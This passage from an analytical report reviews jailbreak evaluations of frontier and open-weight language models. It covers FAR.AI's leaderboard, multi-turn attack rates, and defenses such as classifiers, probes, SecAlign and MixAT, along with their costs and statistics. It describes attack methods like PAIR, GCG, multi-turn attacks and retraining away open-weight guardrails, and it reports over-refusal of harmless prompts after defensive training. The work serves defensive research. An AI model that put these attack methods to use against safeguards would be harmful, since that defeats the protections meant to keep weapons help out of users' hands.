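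The public announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports these numbers less precisely. It describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, although a universal jailbreak had to work in only one. It also gives $24 as the cost for cyber, Grok's weakest domain. That figure presumably comes from the simple average, because in the other estimate cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains. Both estimates rank the models in the same order, but they rank the domains differently.

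### How far to trust the ranking

Every attack in the test was static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that revise a prompt after seeing the model's response, including GCG, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. They acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK's AI Security Institute reported that jailbreaks had succeeded against every frontier model his team tested, though with increasing effort. The talk is undated but comes from around the time of GPT-5, so it doesn't cover the models on the leaderboard.

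Cisco's researchers did use attacks that adapt over several turns. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes tests of 15 closed models with about 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 multi-turn attacks. According to Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the success rate rose from 2.19% for single prompts to 11.16% over several turns on Claude Opus 4.5, from 2.74% to 24.68% on GPT-5.4, and from about 18% to 73% on Gemini 3 Pro. The highest rate was 88.3%, for Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off, and turning reasoning on roughly halved it. These are older models, but the order of the four developers is similar to FAR.AI's. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn rate, about 8%, though it did relatively badly on single prompts.

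Another limitation is the automated grader, GPT-5.4-mini, which counted an answer as a jailbreak only if it passed checks for compliance, relevance and harmful detail. On 600 responses that people had also labeled, it wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed 23.6% of the true ones. If it missed jailbreaks evenly, an attack that worked on every request would score only 76.4%, just above the threshold for a universal jailbreak. In biology, where it missed a third, the same attack would score about 67% and fall below the threshold. The misses can't have been even, since the test did find universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3. Still, their absence on Grok 4.5 is weak evidence that xAI fixed the problem.

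The jailbreaks that the grader missed probably don't explain the gap between the developers. People checked 200 responses from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks. But because there were none to detect, the check couldn't measure how many the grader would miss on those models.

FAR.AI also has working ties to some of the companies it ranks. It had attacked versions of Anthropic's second-generation classifiers, and its *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* describes disclosing other findings to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025. Developers that have already seen FAR.AI's methods have had a chance to defend against them. These ties don't fully explain the ranking, since Google did badly. The security vendor F5 also found the same extremes. Its *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap. Security Is Not* (2026) put Claude Fable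 5 at the top of its August index and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

### Would publicly described defenses close the gap?

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with the results. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, current safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the tested kinds reliably obtains usable help in the five domains. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring the model's hidden reasoning and activations, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's, and testing combinations of jailbreaks. Their recommendations don't include perplexity filters, smoothing, circuit breakers or latent adversarial training.

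According to the announcement, every weakness FAR.AI found already has a defense that other developers have described publicly and run in production. The results give this some support, because the two companies whose models resisted the attacks had been working on layered defenses for more than a year. Anthropic had done so since it put classifiers on Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI since it released ChatGPT agent that July.

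FAR.AI didn't test Grok or Gemini with the recommended layers added, or Claude and GPT with their layers removed, so its results can't separate the effect of the filters from that of better refusal training. SecureBio's method of switching off the classifiers would be a better way to separate them. xAI's framework already lists input and output filters, and Grok 4.5 still did worst, so having the right kinds of layers is evidently not enough. A competitor that copied Anthropic's published design would still lack Anthropic's attack data and experience of fixing failures. The claim is plausible if it means the engineering is possible, but the year or more of work suggests it isn't quick.

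Google reports using activation probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, but FAR.AI tested Gemini 3.1 Pro through the API, where those probes may not run. The probes also screened only for cyber misuse, one of the five domains. Gemini's poor result therefore doesn't show how well the probes work.

### Models released since July

FAR.AI promised to update the leaderboard with each major release, but in November its announcement still covered only the July models. The best comparison of newer models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. The rates for chemical and biological weapons were 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% and 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol, and 5.7% and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. OpenAI and Google are both Gray Swan customers.

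Even at these low rates, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 attempts at a rate of 5.7%, and after about 50 at a rate of 1.4%. The figures can't be compared with FAR.AI's, because a break on one request is much less than a universal jailbreak.

xAI may have improved. A later edition of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, ahead of several Claude and GPT models. This is weak evidence, because F5 sells AI security products and its index measures something different from FAR.AI's test.

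### Why open-weight models need different defenses

All the models on FAR.AI's leaderboard run on their developers' servers, so the developers can filter prompts, read activations, stop answers or close accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model runs it on their own computer with software they choose. Guard classifiers and activation probes are additions to the model, so a person who wants harmful answers can leave them out. The developer can't see the conversations or fix copies that people have already downloaded.

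Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of their harmful requests and to produce sample answers for the grading. They also had open-weight models rate the requests, because closed models often refused.

Open guards such as Meta's Llama Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard do nothing to stop a malicious user who has the weights of the model being guarded. Publishing them doesn't show that either company runs them in its own chatbots.

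Outside tests show how some open-weight models behave by default. Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives scores on HarmBench, where 1 is the safest result. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.66 and DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.47. Among the closed models, GPT-5 scored 0.98, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.92, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.65 and Grok 4 0.40. So an unmodified open-weight model can refuse as often as a closed one. Multi-turn attacks are a bigger problem, and in an earlier Cisco study of eight open-weight models, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against Mistral Large-2.

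Defenses trained into a model's weights, such as refusal training, representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, are included when someone downloads the model. They are most useful when a company hosts the model for customers who can only send text. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Zico Kolter made a similar point about Gray Swan's tracker. He said a company hosting an open-weight model itself would want to know that it has reasonable alignment built in.

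These defenses offer much less protection against someone who has the weights and can retrain the model. FAR.AI's *Red-Teaming & Evaluation* called the guardrails of DeepSeek-R1 and other open-weight models "illusory and easily removed". It reached the same conclusion about GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, closed models that customers could fine-tune. Hosting a model therefore protects it less when customers can fine-tune it, although the developer can still filter the fine-tuned model's answers.

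Makers of open-weight models have few other options, so rerouting and latent adversarial training should interest them more than they interest Anthropic or OpenAI. One recent hint of such use is a December 2, 2026 entry in the change log of Gray Swan's tracker, which lists prompt-injection results for "Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Gray Swan Cygnet)". Nemotron is NVIDIA's open-weight model, and Gray Swan used the name Cygnet for its version of Llama-3 with circuit breakers. The label may mean that Gray Swan has hardened an open-weight model again, but the log has no information on how it did so or whether NVIDIA will release the result.

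## Whether tests on small models carry over, and what a convincing test costs

Most of the evidence for smoothing, circuit breakers and latent adversarial training comes from models with seven or eight billion parameters. A frontier developer has to guess how these defenses would behave on a much larger model that has had more refusal training, accepts very long inputs, reasons before it answers and can operate software.

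These differences can make a small-model result look too good or too bad. Extra refusal training leaves a defense less to fix, and a model that reasons about a request may detect its purpose. But long inputs and tools give attackers new places to hide a request. Google's probes, for example, missed nearly all the attacks in long prompts when trained only on short ones. Attackers can also use a capable model's skills, such as reassembling a question scattered through a computer program or writing the answer as a riddle. A small model would probably fail at these tasks, so the attack would count as a failure in a small-model test.

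### Does size make a model more robust?

The most systematic evidence on model size comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), in which Howe, McKenzie and colleagues at FAR.AI attacked two families of open-weight models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). They stopped at 14 billion because they lacked the compute for larger models. Most of the models were classifiers for simple tasks, such as detecting spam, that even tiny models do well.

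Without safety training, larger models weren't reliably more robust. GCG succeeded against the smallest Pythia model on nearly every film review and against the largest on fewer than 20%. But on spam, it worked better against a 6.7-billion-parameter model than a 124-million-parameter one, and in a task about comparing the lengths of words, size made no visible difference. The chat versions of Qwen2.5, tested on harmful questions, became steadily more robust with size. Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training those models had already received.

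Adversarial training worked at every model size. After five rounds, GCG's success rate on several tasks fell from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer training examples to reach a given level of robustness but more compute overall. That should suit frontier developers, which have plenty of compute but a limited supply of good attacks from skilled people.

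The team then moved the adversarial string, which had been at the end of the prompt during training. When the string sat 90% of the way through the prompt, the larger models kept most of their protection, while the smaller ones improved slowly with more training or stopped improving. When it came at the beginning, no model resisted reliably. Tests on small models may therefore underestimate how well a defense handles slightly unfamiliar attacks on larger models, but even the larger models didn't reliably resist very unfamiliar ones.

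For a model of fixed size, attackers had the advantage. When the defender doubled the compute spent on adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate by less than doubling its own compute. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually gain the advantage. But this projection is based on classifiers of at most about 12 billion parameters and attacks that used optimized strings, so it is a weak guide to how well persuasive prompts would work on a frontier chatbot.

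### How the attacker's ability affects the result

The result of an attack such as PAIR depends on the attacking model as well as the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how much the attacking model matters by testing more than 600 pairings of 22 attacking models with 29 targets. They first fine-tuned the attacking models to stop them refusing to take part. They then used PAIR, TAP and two other attacks, with up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests.

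More capable models were better attackers. Their average success rose almost in a straight line with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For any one target, the success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

log[ASR / (1 − ASR)] = a + b × gap

Here gap is how much more capable the attacker is than the target, and the researchers fitted a and b separately for each target. Across targets, the best success rate any attacker achieved fell quickly once the target was more capable than the strongest attacker.

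Earlier studies usually used models such as Vicuna-13B or Mixtral as attackers, because models with more safety training tend to refuse to write jailbreaks. These attackers may be strong enough to test a defense on a seven-billion-parameter model. Against a frontier model, they would mostly fail even without the defense, so the test would show little about how much the defense helps. Old results on small models may also overstate how well a defense works today, because anyone can now repeat the attack with a better attacker.

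Results on small models can sometimes predict results on large ones. A curve that Panfilov and colleagues fitted to the Qwen2.5 family closely matched attack success rates against reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. But Llama-3-8B and three sizes of Llama-2 were far more robust than their capability predicted. Researchers used Llama-2-7B or Llama-3-8B to test SmoothLLM, representation rerouting and latent adversarial training, so some of the field's standard test models are poor stand-ins even for other models of similar ability.

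Replaying prompts that worked on a small model adds another uncertainty. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested 10,329 jailbreak prompts on 20 open-weight models. The more similarly two models represented text, the better a prompt's strength against one predicted its success against the other. Outsiders can't inspect a closed model's representations, so when a replayed attack fails, they can't easily tell whether a defense stopped it or the prompt suited a different model.

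### Methods, settings and success rates

There is fairly good evidence that published defense methods carry over from small models to a developer's larger ones, but the settings their inventors tuned and the reported attack success rates carry over much less reliably.

The clearest example of a method that needed new settings is *SecAlign* (2024), a defense against prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. It trains a model to answer the user's request and ignore instructions hidden in the data it reads. The paper reported almost no loss of usefulness. But when Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Llama-3.3-70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the share of ordinary web-navigation tasks the model completed fell from 62.2% to 45.9%.

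One cause was that the hidden instructions in the training examples always came at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whichever instruction came last. In some agent tasks, the user's own request comes last, and the model returned an empty answer. Chen and colleagues moved about half of the hidden instructions to the beginning, which raised completion on another set of agent tasks from 15.5% to 84.5%. They also replaced outdated example answers with ones the model had written itself. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the revised defense lowered scores by at most 2.7 points on any of eight usefulness tests and cut the success rate of injections on one benchmark from 53.8% to 0.5%.

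The basic method worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, but only after the team changed the training examples. The model's size may not have caused the problem, because the team also used a wider range of tests. Smaller models that nobody had tried on agent tasks could have had the same flaw.

*MixAT* provides the best replication of a jailbreak defense across model sizes. Its method trains on attacks in real text and attacks on embeddings together. The table shows the share of 40 harmful requests on which at least one of several attacks succeeded, and the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that the model answered.

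| Model | Harmful requests broken, before → after | Harmless prompts answered, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 100% → 15% | 98.8% → 74.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 90% → 25% | 98.0% → 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100% → 15% | 99.2% → 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% → 7.5% | 98.8% → 47.2% |

The protection held up at every size, which is good evidence that the method isn't limited to seven-billion-parameter models. The drawback also appeared at every size, and the defended 32-billion-parameter model refused more than half of the harmless prompts. The table can't show whether protection improves with size, because the 7.5% is three requests out of 40, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 20%, and the models come from different families.

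The same team had much more trouble with latent adversarial training. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the Llama-3 model that the method's inventors had released. When the team retrained the model with the public code, the figure was 67.5%. On Zephyr-7B, it was 97.5% with one version of the method. Another version reduced this to 52.5%, but accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 81.0% to 31.7%. These models are all about the same size, so a developer could expect at least as much trouble with a model a hundred times larger.

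*Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) is the broadest study of transferring a defense between models. It covered 82 models from 24 providers, ranging from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The defense was a single example of an attack and a refusal, placed before the user's prompt. For each of 23 models, the researchers tried 220 such examples and chose the one that stopped the most attacks. They then used the chosen examples on other models.

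The examples worked better on models that behaved like the model they came from. Helm and colleagues measured this similarity by comparing the models' answers to the same questions. An example from the most similar model lowered the attack success rate by 32.7 percentage points on average, compared with 28.6 points for an example from another model by the same provider. With a stricter judge, which used a language model instead of a list of refusal phrases, the reductions were 22.1 and 21.2 points, so the advantage of matching by behavior may be small.

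The effect that carried over between models may have been mainly a greater readiness to refuse. When the 23 models used their own best examples, the share of harmless requests they answered fell from 73% to 41%. On attacks the team had held back, the loss of harmless answers roughly cancelled the gain in safety. The study also covers only this kind of defense, so it doesn't show whether rerouting or probes would carry over as easily.

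Attack success rates don't carry over reliably, even between system prompts on the same model. Helm and colleagues tested Gemma-3-4B with 100 system prompts, and the rate ranged from 22% to 80%. Pratap and colleagues found that a smoothing defense with fixed settings had different effects on different models.

Small samples also make results harder to interpret. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), 12 of 20 jailbreaks succeeded against Mistral-7B with paraphrasing and 10 of 20 without it. The paper says the difference is too small to support a strong claim. A developer who saw only the percentages, 60% and 50%, might conclude that paraphrasing helps jailbreaks succeed.

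### What the parts of a test cost

Training is often the cheapest part. The table combines budgets from several studies. Its figure for the automated search is the number of jailbreaks FAR.AI found on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro multiplied by the average cost it reported for each.

| Work | Scale | Published or implied cost |
|---|---|---|
| Latent adversarial training (*MixAT*) | One run, 7 to 14 billion parameters | $7 to $11 |
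| MixAT training (*MixAT*) | One run, 7 to 32 billion parameters | $8 to $53 |
| R2D2 training (*MixAT*) | One run, 7 billion parameters | $192 |
| Moving prompt examples between models (Helm and colleagues) | About 1.5 million queries | About $1,000 |
| Automated jailbreak search (FAR.AI) | 1,000 variants against one model | About $3,700 to $5,000 |
| Human attacks on Anthropic's final system (*Constitutional Classifiers++*) | About 1,736 hours | Top rewards of up to $35,000 |

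MixAT's training cost grew roughly in proportion to model size. If that continued, one run on a trillion-parameter model would cost less than $2,000. The real cost would be higher, because the model would have to be spread over many machines and the developer would need several runs to find good settings. Still, the computing cost would not deter a company that trains frontier models. Outsiders can't do the training because they don't have the weights.

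Evaluation was the tighter constraint for the MixAT team. Running every attack against every model took so much compute that they used only 40 harmful requests, even with computing resources from Google Cloud.

The cost of skilled attackers is harder to estimate. Anthropic's bounty program paid for successful reports, so participants bore most of the risk of finding nothing. A group that hired testers for 1,736 hours at a hypothetical $100 an hour would spend about $174,000. It would also need people who could tell a useful answer about a weapon from a plausible but wrong one, or a grading system that experts had checked.

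Testing an activation probe takes little more compute than running the protected model. Anthropic's researchers found that moving stored activations was so slow that recomputing them during training was better. They could then train several probes at once on the same activations. An academic group can test probes on an open-weight model of 70 billion parameters, as McKenzie and colleagues did, but it can't test them on Claude or Gemini unless the developer provides access to the model's activations.

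Realistic harmless traffic is the hardest part of a convincing test to obtain. Developers have it in their logs, but users' privacy is a good reason not to share it. Public collections such as WildChat are the closest substitute.

### How many requests and attempts are enough

Suppose a developer wants to know that a filter wrongly blocks fewer than 0.05% of harmless requests. If the true rate were exactly 0.05%, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n independent requests would be (1 − 0.0005)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be no more than 5%, so

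n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0005) ≈ 6,000

A filter needs a false-alarm rate well below 0.05% to have a good chance of passing. With a true rate of 0.025%, it would get through 6,000 requests without a false alarm only 22% of the time. At 0.01%, it would pass 55% of the time.

Measuring the rate takes far more data than setting a limit on it. To estimate a rate p to within 20% of its value, again with 95% confidence, the developer needs

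n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

For p = 0.05%, this gives about 190,000 requests, of which about 96 would be false alarms. Reviewers would need to read only the flagged requests, to remove any that were harmful. The formula assumes the requests are independent. If a few chemistry students sent many of the flagged ones, the estimate would be less precise than it appears.

The running time depends on the defense. A guard that takes 50 milliseconds per request could check 190,000 requests in under three hours. SmoothLLM would take about nine days on one GPU, at the 4.2 seconds per request that Robey and colleagues measured with ten copies of each prompt.

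Successful attacks on a good defense are even rarer than false alarms, so it is even harder to compare two good defenses by how often attacks succeed. Anthropic's red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, and 13 in 695,000 on the older design. The older design's rate is 3.7 times higher, which looks decisive but rests on only 14 vulnerabilities.

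A simple check is to assume that both systems have the same underlying rate and that findings follow a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events. Each of the 14 findings then has a chance of 198 / (198 + 695), or 22.2%, of coming from the newer system. The probability that it accounts for at most one of them is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.03 + 0.12 = 0.15

If the two systems were equally secure, a result at least this favorable to the newer one would occur about 15% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.6, which would mean the older system is safer, to more than 150. The newer system may well be better, but these counts aren't enough to establish that.

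The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same small chance of success, regardless of the others. Real attackers refine one idea over hundreds of attempts, and someone who finds a weakness may report several versions of it. This clustering usually makes the evidence weaker than the calculation suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers++* also reports that the older classifiers guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer ones Sonnet 4.5, and that between the two campaigns the team replaced four of the eight questions and increased the rewards for the most general attacks. Because of these changes, even a much smaller p-value would not show that the classifiers alone made the difference.

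If further testing of the newer system produced findings at the same rate, reaching two in 396,000 attempts, the p-value would fall to about 0.05, the conventional threshold. That would take roughly another 1,700 hours of red-teaming. Few universities could pay for that, and they would have to pay again whenever the developer changed the system substantially.

### What groups with little compute can do

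A small group can test the assumption behind a defense without reproducing a frontier system. Pratap and colleagues ran their whole audit, 13,800 records on six models, on one NVIDIA workstation. Erase-and-check assumes that a jailbreak has a suffix it can delete. Whether a fluent jailbreak has one depends on the text, not on the model's size, so if the assumption is false, the guarantee fails for a frontier model too. A good result on a small model is less informative, because a larger model may be open to attacks that the small one couldn't carry out.

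Testing several sizes costs little more than testing one. By MixAT's estimates, training all four models in the table above costs little more than $100 in rented GPU time. A defense that works on models from 7 to 32 billion parameters is still unproven at frontier scale, but a developer would learn more from the trend than from another result on Llama-3-8B. Using the same tests of harmless prompts at every size would help, since over-refusal may change even when protection doesn't.

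Public conversations are useful for setting thresholds. Anthropic tuned the main classifiers in three of its systems to flag 0.1% of WildChat, and those systems refused between 0.036% and 0.073% of production traffic. WildChat therefore overstated the refusal rate, but by less than a factor of three. It contains about a million conversations, more than enough for the calculation that needs 190,000. These results come from one company's weapons filters, and a cyberattack filter might behave differently on a coding assistant's traffic.

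Helm and colleagues predicted a new model's vulnerability from its answers to a few questions and the known results for similar models. With ten questions, their method identified the most vulnerable quarter of models with a score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect and random guessing would get about 0.25. A group with a small budget could use the method to decide which models need a full test with more expensive attacks.

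Published methods are more useful when others can rerun them. The difficulty with latent adversarial training shows that code alone may not be enough, and that researchers should also release the trained model, the exact settings and the results of failed runs. Testing each component separately also helps. For example, Chen and colleagues separately measured the effect of moving the hidden instructions, so another team can adopt that change without copying everything else.

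Groups can also share the cost of attackers. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defenses in one study, which spread the work of building strong attacks across all of them. University teams could enter several defenses in one paid competition, with the same harmful requests, judge and rewards for each. They would need to agree on a false-alarm rate beforehand, since a defense that refuses almost everything would otherwise win.

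### What compute grants and lab partnerships supply

Grants of computing time cover training runs, automated attacks and tests on larger open-weight models. With such grants, Howe and colleagues could have tested models above 14 billion parameters, and the MixAT team could have used more than 40 requests. Researchers would still lack a closed model's weights and activations, its users' harmless requests, and permission to attack a commercial service whose terms forbid it.

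A partnership with a developer can supply some of what is missing. The 2024 SecAlign work had support from the Meta-BAIR Commons, a program connecting Meta with Berkeley's AI researchers, and from the US National Science Foundation and other funders. Three of the four researchers on the follow-up worked at Meta, one of them also at Berkeley. The team tested the method on models of up to 70 billion parameters and on Llama 4 Scout, and released the 70-billion-parameter version under a license that allows commercial use. They did not report that Meta uses it in a product.

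Access to a developer's models and systems can matter more than compute. SecureBio found the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's refusals because OpenAI let it test the model with the biological classifiers switched off, which it could not have done by renting more hardware. Anthropic's researchers also found that bugs in the software around a classifier can create effective jailbreaks, so an outside group would need access to the running system as well as the model to check the defense that users get.

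A developer that grants such access chooses its partners and can restrict what they publish, and a partner that depends on continued access has a reason to soften its criticism. Outsiders could send the developer a filter to run on real traffic, and the developer could return only the false-alarm counts. This would let a university measure a false-alarm rate of 0.05% without seeing private conversations, though it would have to trust the developer's count.
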